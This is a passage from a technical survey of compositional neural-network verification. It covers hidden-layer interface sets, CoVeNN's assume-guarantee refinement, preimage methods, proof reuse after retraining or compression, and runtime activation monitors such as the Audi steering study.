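| | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range to intruder | 36,000 to 60,760 | 12,000 to 62,000 | above 55,947.691 |
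| Width of the heading interval (radians) | 0.01 | 0.005 | 6.28 |
| Training inputs that satisfy the pattern | 195 of 195 | 5,276 of 7,618 | 256 of 441 |
| Direct proof with Reluplex | 31 minutes | none after 12 hours | 5 hours |
| Proof using the pattern | 7 minutes | 1 hour, then 2 hours 10 minutes | 6 minutes, then 1 hour 30 minutes |

Only property 1 has a proof that uses an interface set. Its coverage proof shows that each of the 48 neurons in the strengthened pattern stays either on or off throughout the region. Layer 5 neurons rarely change state within this region, which makes this a favourable case for an on/off pattern.

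For the other two properties, the training data alone disproves coverage. The pattern fails on 2,342 sampled inputs for property 2 and on 185 for property 3. The researchers therefore divided the permitted region instead:

1. For each training input in the region that satisfied the layer 5 pattern, they recorded the states of all the neurons in the first five layers. Each combination of states is a closed pattern, so the inputs that share it form a convex region.
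2. They had Reluplex check that the permitted inputs in each of these regions get the right advice. With five of the six hidden layers fixed, only 50 neurons remain undecided.
3. They fitted a box of inputs inside each region, cut the permitted inputs outside the boxes into parts, and had Reluplex check every part.

The proof is sound because any permitted input lies either in one of the boxes or in one of the remaining parts. Every check runs all the way to the network's output, rather than joining two proofs at layer 5. According to a footnote in the paper, the pattern guaranteed the advice only after it was strengthened, so proving that inputs satisfy the original pattern would not have been enough. Here the recorded activations only helped decide how to divide up the inputs.

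The table's two times for each of these properties are for steps 2 and 3, which ran as parallel jobs. The time for step 3 is the longest job's. The paper compares these times with single runs of Reluplex on the undivided problem, but doesn't give the number of jobs or their total running time. If all eight of the server's cores were busy throughout, property 3 would have used almost 13 core-hours, compared with five hours for the direct proof.

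The waiting time clearly fell, but the total computation may have risen. A fairer comparison would also have split the region into parts without using any pattern and checked them in parallel. Finishing property 2 is still an achievement, since the direct run never finished it.

### Correcting a guess instead of discarding it

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a system whose use of samples cannot make the proof unsound. CoVeNN cuts a network into two or more subnetworks and places a box at each cut. An existing verifier, either NeuralSAT or αβ-CROWN, carries out the proof. CoVeNN needs no training data because its input regions are explicitly defined and it can generate its own samples.

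The main purpose of splitting the network is to save memory. On a 24-gigabyte graphics card, both verifiers ran out of memory on image classifiers with more than nine residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them). CoVeNN chooses the cuts automatically. It gives priority to cuts that come late in the network and have few values crossing them, and it makes each subnetwork as large as the verifier can handle.

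For a network with one cut, the procedure has six steps:

1. Compute a sound box. The verifier calculates limits for each cut-layer neuron that hold for every permitted input, so coverage holds by construction. If the verifier can also prove sufficiency for this box, the proof is complete.
2. Compute a sampled box. Starting from sampled inputs, a gradient search changes the input to push each neuron's value as low and then as high as it can. The extremes it finds form a box inside the sound one.
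3. Interpolate. For each neuron, CoVeNN guesses limits between the two boxes.
4. Verify. The verifier tries to prove the guessed limits for the P neurons with the widest guessed intervals.
5. Loosen. Where a guess fails, CoVeNN moves the limit outwards by the amount the verifier could not prove.
6. Check sufficiency for the corrected box. If this fails, return to step 2, for up to four rounds.

With more than one cut, the corrected box at one cut becomes the permitted region for the next subnetwork.

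The interpolation uses a factor F between 0 and 1:

L_guess = L_sampled − F · (L_sampled − L_sound)

U_guess = U_sampled + F · (U_sound − U_sampled)

With F = 0 the guess is the sampled box, and with F = 1 it is the sound box.

The loosening step works because these verifiers return a number as well as a verdict. To check that zᵢ is at least L_guess, the verifier computes a value ℓ and proves that zᵢ − L_guess ≥ ℓ for every permitted input. If ℓ is zero or more, the guess holds. If ℓ is negative, the verifier has not proved the guess, but it has proved that zᵢ ≥ L_guess + ℓ, and CoVeNN uses that weaker limit. For an upper limit, the verifier proves that U_guess − zᵢ ≥ ℓ, and the weaker limit is U_guess − ℓ.

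### The procedure on the running example

The running example can be cut at layer 2. In the tightest covering box at layer 1, a runs from 0.6 to 3 and b from 0 to 2.4, so interval arithmetic puts 0.5a − 0.2b between −0.18 and 1.5. At layer 2, c therefore lies between 0 and 1.5, and d is zero because the sum that enters it is always negative. This box is sound but not sufficient, because the scores tie when c is zero.

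The four sampled inputs from the section on regions gave c between 0.3 and 1.3. With F = 0.5, the guessed range for c is 0.15 to 1.4. An exact verifier working from the original inputs finds that c can be as low as 0.02, so ℓ is −0.13 and the lower limit becomes 0.15 − 0.13 = 0.02. The upper limit holds. The corrected box has c between 0.02 and 1.4 and d equal to zero, and it meets both conditions.

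The four sampled inputs missed the lowest value of c by a wide margin, but the proof still succeeded. A gradient search would have found 0.02, since c falls steadily towards the corner (1, 0.4), and the guess of 0.01 would then have passed immediately.

At layer 1, no box meets both conditions, so the same procedure fails no matter how many rounds it runs. CoVeNN would return "unknown" for a true property. Because CoVeNN uses only boxes, the only remedy is to cut the network at a different layer.

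The submission draft of *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* includes an example with two cut-layer neurons, but the printed limits do not match the formula. The sound box is ±5 and ±10, and the sampled box is ±2 and ±4. With F = 0.5, the guess should be ±3.5 and ±7. The draft gives ±3 and ±5, and Duong and colleagues repeat those numbers in their conference slides. No single value of F produces both limits, since F would have to be one third for the first neuron and one sixth for the second.

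The mistake probably does not affect the example's conclusion. The verifier later proves the limits ±4 and ±7, and it could presumably reach the same limits from the correct guess. The slides also use crosses to mark the two smaller boxes as not sufficient, but mark the larger one as sufficient. This cannot be literally true, because any box inside a sufficient box is also sufficient. The crosses may mean only that CoVeNN had no usable proof at that stage.

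### Why the samples cannot make the proof wrong

The draft proves soundness in three theorems. The first extends the split-proof rule to a chain: if every permitted input lands in the first box, every vector in each box lands in the next, and every vector in the last box gives an acceptable output, then the property holds for the whole network. The second uses the inequality above to show that a loosened limit is valid. The third combines them to show that if the underlying verifier is sound, the property is true whenever CoVeNN reports a proof.

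The sampled values do not appear in the finished proof, so a poor sample can waste time or leave the box too loose, but it cannot cause a false property to be proved.

Although the final limits come from the verifier, guessing probably helps because verifiers of this kind divide a hard problem into cases and can stop when the target is proved, so the guess sets how much precision is needed. Duong and colleagues found that the exact guess made little difference. With 128 neurons per round, changing F from one third to one half changed the number of solved problems by one.

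The number of neurons per round mattered more. CoVeNN solved 83 problems with 64 neurons, 95 in the best setting with 128, and 91 or 92 with 256, where the extra checks often used up the time limit.

### What CoVeNN could prove

Duong and colleagues tested seven networks with 20 properties each. Four are residual networks that classify small photographs, and each property is that slight changes to an image do not change its class. The other three are variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image and then reconstruct it. For these, the reconstruction must stay close to the original image when the input changes slightly. Each problem had a one-hour time limit.

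The columns below give the number of properties proved. "Split only" means that CoVeNN stopped after trying the sound box.

| Network | Neurons | CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | Split only | NeuralSAT alone | αβ-CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, base | 43,000 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| VAE, wide | 86,000 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VAE, deep | 44,000 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet, 6 blocks | 283,000 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
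| ResNet, 12 blocks | 627,000 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet, 18 blocks | 700,000 | 18 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet, 36 blocks | 1,032,000 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (of 140) | | 95 | 45 | 14 | 11 |

The published abstract gives the same numbers of networks and properties. Its claim of nearly seven times as many proofs as existing verifiers matches the totals of 95 and 14. The slides confirm the totals of 95, 45 and 14. The breakdown by network and the total of 11 for αβ-CROWN come from the draft.

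Refinement, the part of CoVeNN that uses samples, added 50 proofs, 41 of them for the autoencoders. It added none for the ResNets with 6, 12 and 36 blocks. CoVeNN never split the smallest ResNet, so there was no box to refine. For the other two, all 22 proofs came from splitting the network at a sound box, with no guess from data.

The 18-block network is an exception. Refinement narrowed the ranges of about 6 percent of the neurons at the cuts, by about 5 percent on average, and the number of proofs doubled from 9 to 18. A small reduction can be enough to complete a proof when the box is already almost tight enough.

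The factor of seven depends heavily on the choice of networks. Duong and colleagues looked for problems that existing verifiers couldn't solve, because they considered most competition benchmarks too easy. In a separate test on ResNets with three, six and nine blocks, where NeuralSAT had enough memory, CoVeNN proved as many properties as NeuralSAT alone. CoVeNN's advantage appeared at 12 blocks, where the standalone verifiers ran out of memory on every problem, so on a graphics card with more memory it would first appear in a larger network.

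CoVeNN proved fewer properties, 59, when it used αβ-CROWN instead of NeuralSAT. Most of the gap came from the autoencoders, and Duong and colleagues suspect that αβ-CROWN's limited support for one of the autoencoders' layer types was responsible. No tool could decide 42 of the 140 problems. CoVeNN cannot show that a property is false, because it returns only "proved" or "unknown". It also does not use counterexamples to choose which neurons to tighten, though its developers plan to add this.

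### Sets computed backwards from the output

CoVeNN starts from a box that covers g(X) by construction and then works on sufficiency. Other methods start at the output and approximate h⁻¹(P), the preimage of the acceptable outputs, with a set that is sufficient by construction. They then only have to prove coverage.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) approximates a preimage using linear bounds. Over a bounded region, a verifier finds one linear function that never exceeds the network's score and another that never falls below it. Wherever the lower function meets the requirement, the network must meet it too, so those points form an under-approximation of the preimage. The points where the upper function meets the requirement form an over-approximation. The under-approximation is the useful one for an interface set.

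This method solves the running example at layer 1. Over the sound box there, d is always zero, so y1 − y2 equals 2c. Since ReLU never returns less than its input, c is at least 0.5a − 0.2b, and therefore

y1 − y2 ≥ a − 0.4b

The right-hand side is positive when b < 2.5a, so every vector in the sound box that satisfies this inequality leads to an acceptable output. In terms of the inputs, b − 2.5a equals −1.5x1 + 3.5x2. Its largest value over the permitted region is −0.1, at (1, 0.4), so every permitted input satisfies the inequality. This proves the property with a single slanted line, b = 2.5a. The line's direction comes from the weights after the cut, and recorded activations contain no information about those weights.

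Larger networks rarely have such a simple preimage. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, explain that a preimage can consist of exponentially many polyhedra. *PREMAP* (2024) approximates it with a union of polytopes and is designed to maximize the volume of an under-approximation. Volume is an imperfect goal for a split proof because a set can fill most of the space and still miss some vectors that permitted inputs produce.

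Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* that computing preimage bounds is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. They use randomized decision trees to find candidate regions with statistical guarantees. Using such a region as S would leave sufficiency unproved, which gives up the main advantage of working backwards.

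Recorded activations can also guide a backward method without weakening its guarantee. In *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*, Dathathri, Gao and Murray (2019) work back through the network one layer at a time. At each layer, their program looks for a simple set that contains every vector leading to a chosen kind of output and excludes the recorded activations of sampled inputs with other outputs. If the chosen outputs are the unacceptable ones, every vector outside the set leads to an acceptable output. The recorded activations influence the set's shape, but a solver ensures that it includes every vector leading to an unacceptable output.

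Dathathri and colleagues measured run time on networks with at most four hidden layers of 20 neurons. Run time grew almost linearly with the number of layers but exponentially with the number of neurons per layer. They recommend direct verification for proving only a few simple properties, since the work of representing these sets is worthwhile only when more complex questions follow.

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, a method that handles much larger networks. It computes a set that contains every input leading to given outputs, and it can bound the neurons at any hidden layer. Ordinary bound propagation calculates a layer's bounds only from the layers before it. INVPROP also uses the requirement on the output, so tighter bounds at one layer can tighten the bounds at all the others, and the program goes through the layers repeatedly.

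In one test, a network controlled a simple moving object, and INVPROP searched for the states that would lead to a collision with an obstacle. When the search went back as far as ten steps, the resulting set had 1.46 times the volume of the true one, compared with about 4,000 times for an earlier method. INVPROP took 18 seconds, while the earlier method took 43.

Kotha and colleagues assume that the output violates the property, then use that assumption to tighten the hidden-layer limits. If no permitted input remains, the property holds. The method uses information from both ends of the network instead of finding an S that separates them. They added it to αβ-CROWN and tested it on an object detector with 167,000 neurons. On the 116 problems that were not immediately easy, the number of proofs rose from 48 to 54. On four networks trained on MNIST, it rose from 149 to 154 out of 200.

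These gains are modest, partly because tightening every layer takes time that grows with the square of the network's depth. For the object detector, the researchers therefore applied the method only to the last two intermediate layers. They also expect the method to work best with boxes when there are many dimensions.

A box can be too loose around the bad vectors, just as it can around the reachable ones. In the running example, the vectors in the sound box at layer 1 that lead to a tie have a between 0.6 and 0.96 and b between 1.5 and 2.4. The box with those limits also contains (0.8, 1.6), which the permitted input (1.2, 0.4) produces. Excluding the whole box would exclude this vector, which the network handles correctly, and coverage would fail.

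## Reusing one proved set for many inputs and for retrained networks

A sufficiency proof does not involve the permitted inputs, so an engineer can complete it once and then run only a coverage check on the early layers for each new input region. If retraining changes only one part of the network, the proof about the other part still holds.

### When reuse pays

Let A be the one-off cost of finding S and proving it sufficient, C the cost of one coverage check, and F the cost of a full proof for one region. If every coverage check succeeds, n regions cost A + nC with reuse and nF without it. Reuse is therefore cheaper when

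n > A / (F − C)

When a check fails, the engineer still has to run the full proof. If a share ρ of the checks succeed, the break-even count rises to

n > A / (ρF − C)

Suppose A is 60 minutes, C is 4 minutes and F is 10 minutes. If every check succeeds, reuse saves time after 10 regions. If 70 percent of the checks succeed, it saves time after 20 regions, and if only 40 percent succeed, it never saves time.

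In the ACAS Xu study, using the set on the first region saved at least as much time as it took to establish the set. A second region with the same proof times would have needed only the 2-minute coverage proof. But the pattern covered the permitted inputs for only one of the three properties.

### Templates around one image

Most research on reuse deals with many regions around a single image. To prove that no change to a 2 × 2 patch of an MNIST digit alters its class, a verifier must handle 729 patch positions, each with its own input region. Fischer and colleagues introduced shared certificates for such problems in 2022. The certificate is a template, a hidden-layer set (usually a box) that a verifier has already proved sufficient.

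Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Search for the largest ball around the image that the verifier can prove, where every pixel may change by up to ε.
2. Take the box that the verifier computed for this ball at layer k.
3. Widen the box for as long as the verifier can prove that the later layers give every vector in it the right class.
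4. For each new region, compute a box at layer k. If it lies inside the template, the proof is complete. Otherwise, continue through the remaining layers as usual.

To get a more varied set of templates, the program can repeat this with balls that change only part of the image.

As with CoVeNN's samples, a poor starting point can waste time but cannot make the proof unsound. The verifier proves sufficiency for the whole template, and the box in step 4 contains every vector the new region can produce.

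In the running example, "a ≥ 1 and b ≤ 2.4" is a valid template at layer 1, because it keeps b below 2.5a. A new region with x1 between 1.2 and 1.6 and x2 between −0.2 and 0.1 matches the template, because a lies between 1.1 and 1.8 there and b between 1 and 1.7, so it needs no further work. A region with x1 between 1 and 1.2 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.3 does not match, because a can fall to 0.7. The property is true there too, since b never exceeds 1.5, but this region needs its own proof.

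An engineer can also build templates in advance by drawing a larger box around the verifier's boxes for many training images and proving that the larger box is sufficient. New images might then match it. This is closer to the sampled sets described earlier, but it works only if different images produce similar hidden-layer boxes. Das and colleagues tested only regions around a single image and left reuse across several images to future work.

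### How much a match can save

The verifiers in these studies push bounds through the network one layer at a time. A failed match costs them little, because they continue from layer k with the bounds they already have. Das and colleagues model the speed-up for a network with L layers as

speed-up = 1 / (1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L)

Here m is the number of templates, r the number of regions and ν the cost of one layer. Making a template costs as much as λ full proofs, and η is the cost of comparing a region with one template. Reuse helps only if the share of regions that match, ρ, is above

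(λm/r + ηm/(Lν)) · L/(L − k)

Even if templates added no running time and every region matched one, the speed-up could not exceed L/k, which is about 2.3 at layer 3 of a seven-layer network. Ignoring overheads, a 60 percent match rate at layer 3 gives a speed-up of 1.52, while a 90 percent match rate at layer 5 gives only 1.35 because fewer layers remain to skip. Exact verifiers can gain more, as in the ACAS Xu example, because their running time can grow exponentially with the number of undecided neurons.

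### Where matching fails

Das and colleagues measured match rates on 12 networks, each with seven layers of 200 neurons, using one template per image and layer. Match rates were generally higher at later layers, and higher for networks trained to have provable guarantees. At layer 2 on MNIST, one such network matched about 80 percent of the regions and another less than 60 percent. On CIFAR-10, networks with standard or adversarial training had low match rates at every layer.

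They propose an explanation based on stable neurons. A neuron is stable over a region if the verifier's bounds show that it is always on or always off there. If a template contains several regions, any neuron that is unstable over one of them is also unstable over the template. When the regions have different unstable neurons, the template has all of them. Each one loosens the verifier's bounds, and with enough of them the proof fails.

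The share of neurons that are stable across most regions predicted match rates in nearly all cases. The exceptions were early layers of the CIFAR-10 networks with standard and adversarial training, where many neurons were stable but few regions matched. Stable neurons don't guarantee that a box will match, because two regions can have the same on/off states and still have very different numerical ranges.

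Das and colleagues also built FastCert, which tests templates on 200 sample regions per image and uses a layer only if the estimated match rate is above the minimum. They compared it with the earlier policy of always using one template at layers 2 and 3. The task was to prove that changing any three pixels cannot alter the class, with up to 75,000 regions per image. The table gives some of the results for the verifier DeepZ, with speed-ups relative to using no templates:

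| Network | Fixed layers: matched | Fixed layers: speed-up | FastCert: matched | FastCert: speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large, trained for provable patch robustness | 87.0% | 1.91 | 98.6% | 2.10 |
| MNIST, standard training | 56.0% | 1.21 | 90.2% | 1.34 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.5% | 0.91 | 88.7% | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, large, trained for provable patch robustness | 46.3% | 1.31 | 68.4% | 1.45 |
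| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.0% | 0.92 | 10.2% | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.99 |

Across all 48 combinations of network, verifier and method of generating regions, FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy. Based on the reported figures, it was on average about 1.24 times as fast as using no templates, and in 22 of the 48 cases the gain was 5 percent or less. FastCert often helps mainly by avoiding a slowdown, since the fixed policy made some runs up to 14 percent slower. The earlier shared certificates had reduced verification time by a factor of up to 2.9, but on smaller and more uniform sets of regions.

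### Which proof survives a change

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, study what can be kept when developers retrain a network or discover inputs they had not allowed for. With a single cut layer, their conditions reduce to this table:

| What changes | Coverage | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| More permitted inputs, same network | Prove it for the added inputs | Still holds |
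| Only layers up to the cut | Prove it again for all permitted inputs | Still holds |
| Only layers after the cut | Still holds | Prove it again |
| Layers on both sides | Prove it again | Prove it again |

In the last case, two checks can still run in parallel, and the engineer has to search for a new S only if one of them fails.

A loose set is more likely to remain valid after a change. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, two inputs range from −1 to 1, and interval arithmetic gives a second-layer neuron an upper bound of 12. When the inputs' upper limits rise to 1.1, the interval bound becomes 12.4, which exceeds the old set's limit. But an exact solver shows that the neuron never exceeds 6.2, so the old set still contains all its values over the enlarged input region.

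Enlarging S leaves more margin for coverage but less for sufficiency. In the running example, the set with a ≥ 0.6 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 2.4a is valid at layer 1. Suppose retraining changes one later weight, so that c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.21b). The property is still true for the permitted region, but the scores now tie at (1, 2.4), which is in the set, so sufficiency fails. A set with b ≤ 2.35a would still be sufficient after this change, but it only just covers the permitted inputs, so a small change to the first layer could break coverage. A smaller S is therefore the better choice if developers expect to retrain only the later layers.

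Cheng and Yan keep a set at every layer, which gives them more chances to reuse the old proof. If the new vectors fall outside the old set at one layer, the program computes a larger set there and propagates it forward until the result fits inside an old set at a later layer. The rest of the old proof then applies. In the worst case it never fits, and the whole network needs a new proof.

They also apply the margin argument from the previous section to the output. If every added input is within distance κ of an old one, and ℓ limits how fast the output can change, the old output range grows by at most ℓκ on each side. For example, with ℓ = 100 and κ = 0.02, a range of 1 to 8 becomes −1 to 10, which is acceptable if the allowed range is −10 to 10.

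### A test on a model car

Cheng and Yan tried this on a one-tenth-scale car whose network uses a camera image to pick the next point to steer towards. The verifier could not handle the convolutional layers, so they verified only the layers after them. They set the permitted region for the inputs to those later layers using the smallest and largest values recorded over the whole dataset, plus a buffer. They then drove the car around a track and enlarged the region whenever an image produced a value outside it.

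Checking an enlarged region took between 0.16 and 5.27 percent of the original proof time. Checking a retrained network took between 4.19 and 37.52 percent, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks. The 37.52 percent figure comes from a network whose original proof was fast.

These savings apply to a conditional proof, since the permitted region is itself a sampled set at a hidden layer. The researchers enlarged it because driving had produced values outside it. They also froze the convolutional layers during retraining. Otherwise, the recorded limits would have described the old network, and they would have had to run the dataset through the new one to record them again.

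### Compressed networks

Developers often compress a trained network before deployment by storing its weights at lower precision (quantization) or deleting some of them (pruning). Both changes can affect every layer, so neither condition carries over automatically. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) presents FANC, which transfers templates from the original network to compressed versions.

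FANC runs the reference image through the original and compressed networks and compares their activations at the template layer. It widens the template in the few directions where the activations differ most, and the verifier then proves the adjusted template on the compressed network's later layers. After that, each region needs only a containment check, using bounds computed from the compressed network's early layers. This proves both containment and sufficiency for the compressed network, with one sufficiency proof per template instead of one per region.

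FANC was up to 4.1 times as fast as running DeepZ from scratch on quantized networks, with a median of 1.55 times. On pruned networks, the maximum was 2.8 times and the median 1.48. These speedups depend on the compressed network staying close to the original and may not hold after extensive retraining.

### Reusing what the solver learned

Other methods reuse the verifier's earlier work instead of a hidden-layer set. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses the tree of cases into which an exact verifier divided the old problem. The verifier starts the updated network's proof from an adapted version of this tree and checks the cases again with the new weights. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) improves on this mainly for problems that contain counterexamples. When the property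 was true, its tool performed about as well as the earlier one.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* reuses the conflicts that Marabou records, which are impossible combinations of on/off neuron states. A conflict carries over to a new query only if the network is unchanged and both the input region and the set of bad outputs are the same or smaller. Retraining the network or adding permitted inputs can make an impossible combination possible.

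Learned conflicts are therefore useful earlier than a proved set, while the engineer is still searching for S. If S fails sufficiency and the engineer shrinks it, the sufficiency query covers a smaller input region, so the conflicts already learned from that query remain valid. If S fails coverage and the engineer enlarges it, fewer vectors count as outside S, so the conflicts from the coverage query also remain valid.

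The method has not been tested on interface sets, but it has sped up other sequences of related queries. In searches for the largest provable ball around each of 1,000 MNIST images, average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and searches finished within the time limit rose from 160 to 185. On 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller, where the verifier repeatedly divided the input region, average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds.

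### Limiting the retraining in advance

The proof can also come before the update. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) computes a region of weights in which every network meets a requirement. Developers can then retrain on any data with any algorithm, as long as they move the resulting weights back into the region. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, where a network learns to choose actions.

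The guarantee in the 2025 paper is weaker than a sound proof about every permitted input. Its experiments bound the average error rate on a task, and the bound holds only with a stated probability because the calculation uses a finite sample of that task. An interface set S could remove the need for sampling in part of the problem. If developers froze the layers up to the cut, the coverage proof would still hold, and they would need a region of later-layer weights for which every vector in S still leads to an acceptable output. Because S is an explicit set, a verifier could in principle prove that a region meets this condition without estimating anything from data.

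## Checking each input at run time instead of proving coverage

A sufficiency proof is still useful when nobody can prove coverage, for example because the permitted inputs are realistic camera images with no formal definition. Instead, a runtime monitor can compute g(x) for each input as it arrives, check whether the result lies in S, and raise an alarm if it doesn't.

### A guarantee for one input

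Suppose a verifier has proved that h(S) ⊆ P, and the monitor has checked that g(x) ∈ S for the current input x. Then f(x) ∈ P.

If an input x passes the check, then g(x) is in S, so f(x) = h(g(x)) is in h(S) and therefore in P. This proof does not depend on the permitted region X or on how S was chosen, so it holds even if S was built from a small, biased sample. Poor data makes S miss vectors that ordinary inputs produce, which causes unnecessary alarms.

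In the running example, the first sampled box at layer 1, with a between 1 and 3 and b between 0 and 2, is sufficient but does not cover the permitted region. A monitor using this box would accept the input (1.5, 0), which produces (1.5, 1.5). It would raise an alarm at (1, 0.4), which produces (0.6, 1.4), even though the network gets that input right. If inputs were spread evenly over the permitted region, 11.4 percent would set off a false alarm.

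Before deployment, the engineer knows that every input that passes the check will get an acceptable output, but can only estimate from samples how many inputs will pass.

### What the guarantee requires

The check has to be exact, but computers round their results. Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) presented *Monitizer*, a tool for comparing monitors, and found that the same calculation could differ by up to one millionth between a CPU and a GPU. For a box, this matters only when a value is almost exactly on the boundary. The engineer can allow for it by proving sufficiency for a slightly larger box than the one the monitor checks. Rounding also affects the layers after the cut, so the proof should leave some margin at the output too.

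The system also needs a safe response to an alarm. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) places its monitors in a layer based on Simplex, a design in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complex one. The switch has to be fast. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a driving system that processes ten images a second. At 30 metres per second, the car travels three metres between images. If alarms are frequent, the simple controller drives the car for much of the journey, so it has to drive reasonably well.

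Finally, P must be a property of the output alone. The tutorial lists the usual errors of an object detector: it misses an object, reports one that isn't there, or gets the class or size wrong. Recognising any of these errors requires knowing what was in front of the camera, and the system doesn't have that information at run time.

Given this last requirement, one could object that if P depends only on the output, the system could compute f(x) and check P directly. That would give the same guarantee with no unnecessary alarms. In the running example, comparing y1 with y2 would never raise an alarm in the permitted region, whereas the box raises one for 11.4 percent of it.

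The hidden-layer check can raise an alarm before the later layers have run, and a single check can cover many output properties proved over the same S. It may also detect unusual inputs whose outputs look normal. In the Audi study, Cheng and colleagues argued that engineers should monitor the hidden layer even without a proof, because values outside the recorded range may mean that the training data is incomplete or the car has left the conditions it was designed for.

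### The Audi study

The Audi network suggests the next waypoint and the car's orientation. It is a standby for a conventional system that first identifies objects and lane markings. One requirement is that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. Linear inequalities on the outputs can define "far to the left".

For the right bend, Cheng and colleagues rely on a characteriser, their name for the classifier attached to the cut layer. People label the training images, and the characteriser must classify all of them correctly. Cheng and colleagues then assume that it is also correct on every other image.

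The characteriser and the rest of the driving network both take the cut-layer vector z as input, so the verifier can ignore the earlier layers. The characteriser's output k(z) is 1 when it detects a right bend. The verifier searches S for a vector z with k(z) = 1 and h(z) far to the left.

Two lemmas describe when the absence of such a vector proves the requirement:

- Lemma 1: S contains every vector of the right length, which is the overly conservative case from the first section.
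- Lemma 2: S is smaller but still contains g(x) for every possible input.

A program can compute a valid S for lemma 2 by propagating bounds through the early layers, but that S may be too loose for the proof to succeed. Cheng and colleagues therefore took S to be a polyhedron around the activations of their highway training images. If a neuron's recorded values range from −0.1 to 0.6, the verifier uses that interval as a constraint, and the monitor checks at run time that the neuron's value stays within it.

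This polyhedron may not contain g(x) for every input, so lemma 2 no longer applies. The per-input guarantee applies instead, with P defined as "the characteriser does not report a right bend, or the output is not far left".

The polyhedron sometimes included bounds on the difference between neighbouring neurons. The monitor has to check these bounds too, but a graphics card can do the subtractions in parallel, so this adds little work.

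With this set, they conditionally proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on such a road, and they suspect that the network itself is the cause. Alternatively, the polyhedron may contain vectors that no image produces, or the characteriser may accept gentle bends where driving almost straight is reasonable. The far-left property is also easier to prove from a loose set, because the forbidden outputs are further from the correct ones.

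The system could have enforced the same requirement without a proof by running the characteriser in the car and comparing its output with the suggested steering. With the proof, the monitor only has to check whether each input's activations lie in the polyhedron. The study reports no alarm rate, so it is unclear how often the car would need its fallback.

### The gap the monitor leaves open

Everything so far assumes that the characteriser is always right. Cheng and colleagues also consider what happens when it makes mistakes, using the probabilities of four cases:

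| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Characteriser reports a right bend | α | β |
| Characteriser reports no right bend | γ | 1 − α − β − γ |

The proof covers the images in the first row. The β images are harmless because they only make the proof cover more than it needs to. The γ images are dangerous because the road bends right but the characteriser does not detect the bend, so the proof does not apply. The network may then steer far left without triggering an alarm, since the monitor checks only whether the vector lies in S, not whether the characteriser is correct.

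Cheng and colleagues therefore claim the guarantee only with probability 1 − γ, provided the outputs for the characteriser's training images are also safe. This figure can be misleading when right bends are rare. Suppose 5 percent of images show a right bend and the characteriser misses 4 percent of those. Then γ is only 0.2 percent, but the proof does not cover one right bend in 25. Measuring γ requires new labelled images, because the characteriser can classify all its training images correctly and still make mistakes on others.

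The characteriser is also likely to fail when the driving network does, because both read the same vector. If the early layers turn an image of a right bend into a vector typical of left bends, the characteriser will miss the bend and the later layers may steer left. The monitor would not flag the vector, since it would be within the normal range. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* makes the general point that a monitor is valid only if the representation it reads is correct. A separate network that reads the image itself would be less likely to share the error, but the verifier would then have to analyse the early layers too.

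*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) still describes writing formal specifications over learned representations as an open challenge. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses the related problem that a proof's assumptions may not hold in the deployed system. Its method represents perception errors with confidence intervals and weakens the safety guarantee when a new environment makes the assumptions doubtful. This gives engineers a probability of safe operation rather than a guarantee for each image.

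### Monitors that store on/off patterns

A monitor can also check on/off states instead of numerical ranges. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) run the training images through a classifier and record which neurons are on at a layer near the output. For each class, they store every pattern that a correctly classified image produced. At run time, the network predicts a class, and the monitor raises an alarm if the current pattern is not stored for that class.

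The method stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that tests one neuron at a time and ends in "stored" or "not stored". A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the diagram contains. Building the diagram is harder, and the practical limit is around 200 neurons. For larger layers, the method monitors only the neurons that most affect the predicted class.

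An exact match is often too strict, so the monitor can also accept patterns within a chosen Hamming distance, which is the number of neurons whose states differ. If the stored pattern is 001, a tolerance of one also admits 101, 011 and 000. The program adds these patterns by letting each neuron in turn take either state, which is a standard operation on BDDs.

The researchers tested the monitor on all 40 neurons of a layer in an MNIST network, and on 21 of 84 neurons in a traffic-sign network, where they monitored only the stop sign. They report percentages, which match the counts below for 10,000 digits and apparently 240 traffic-sign images:

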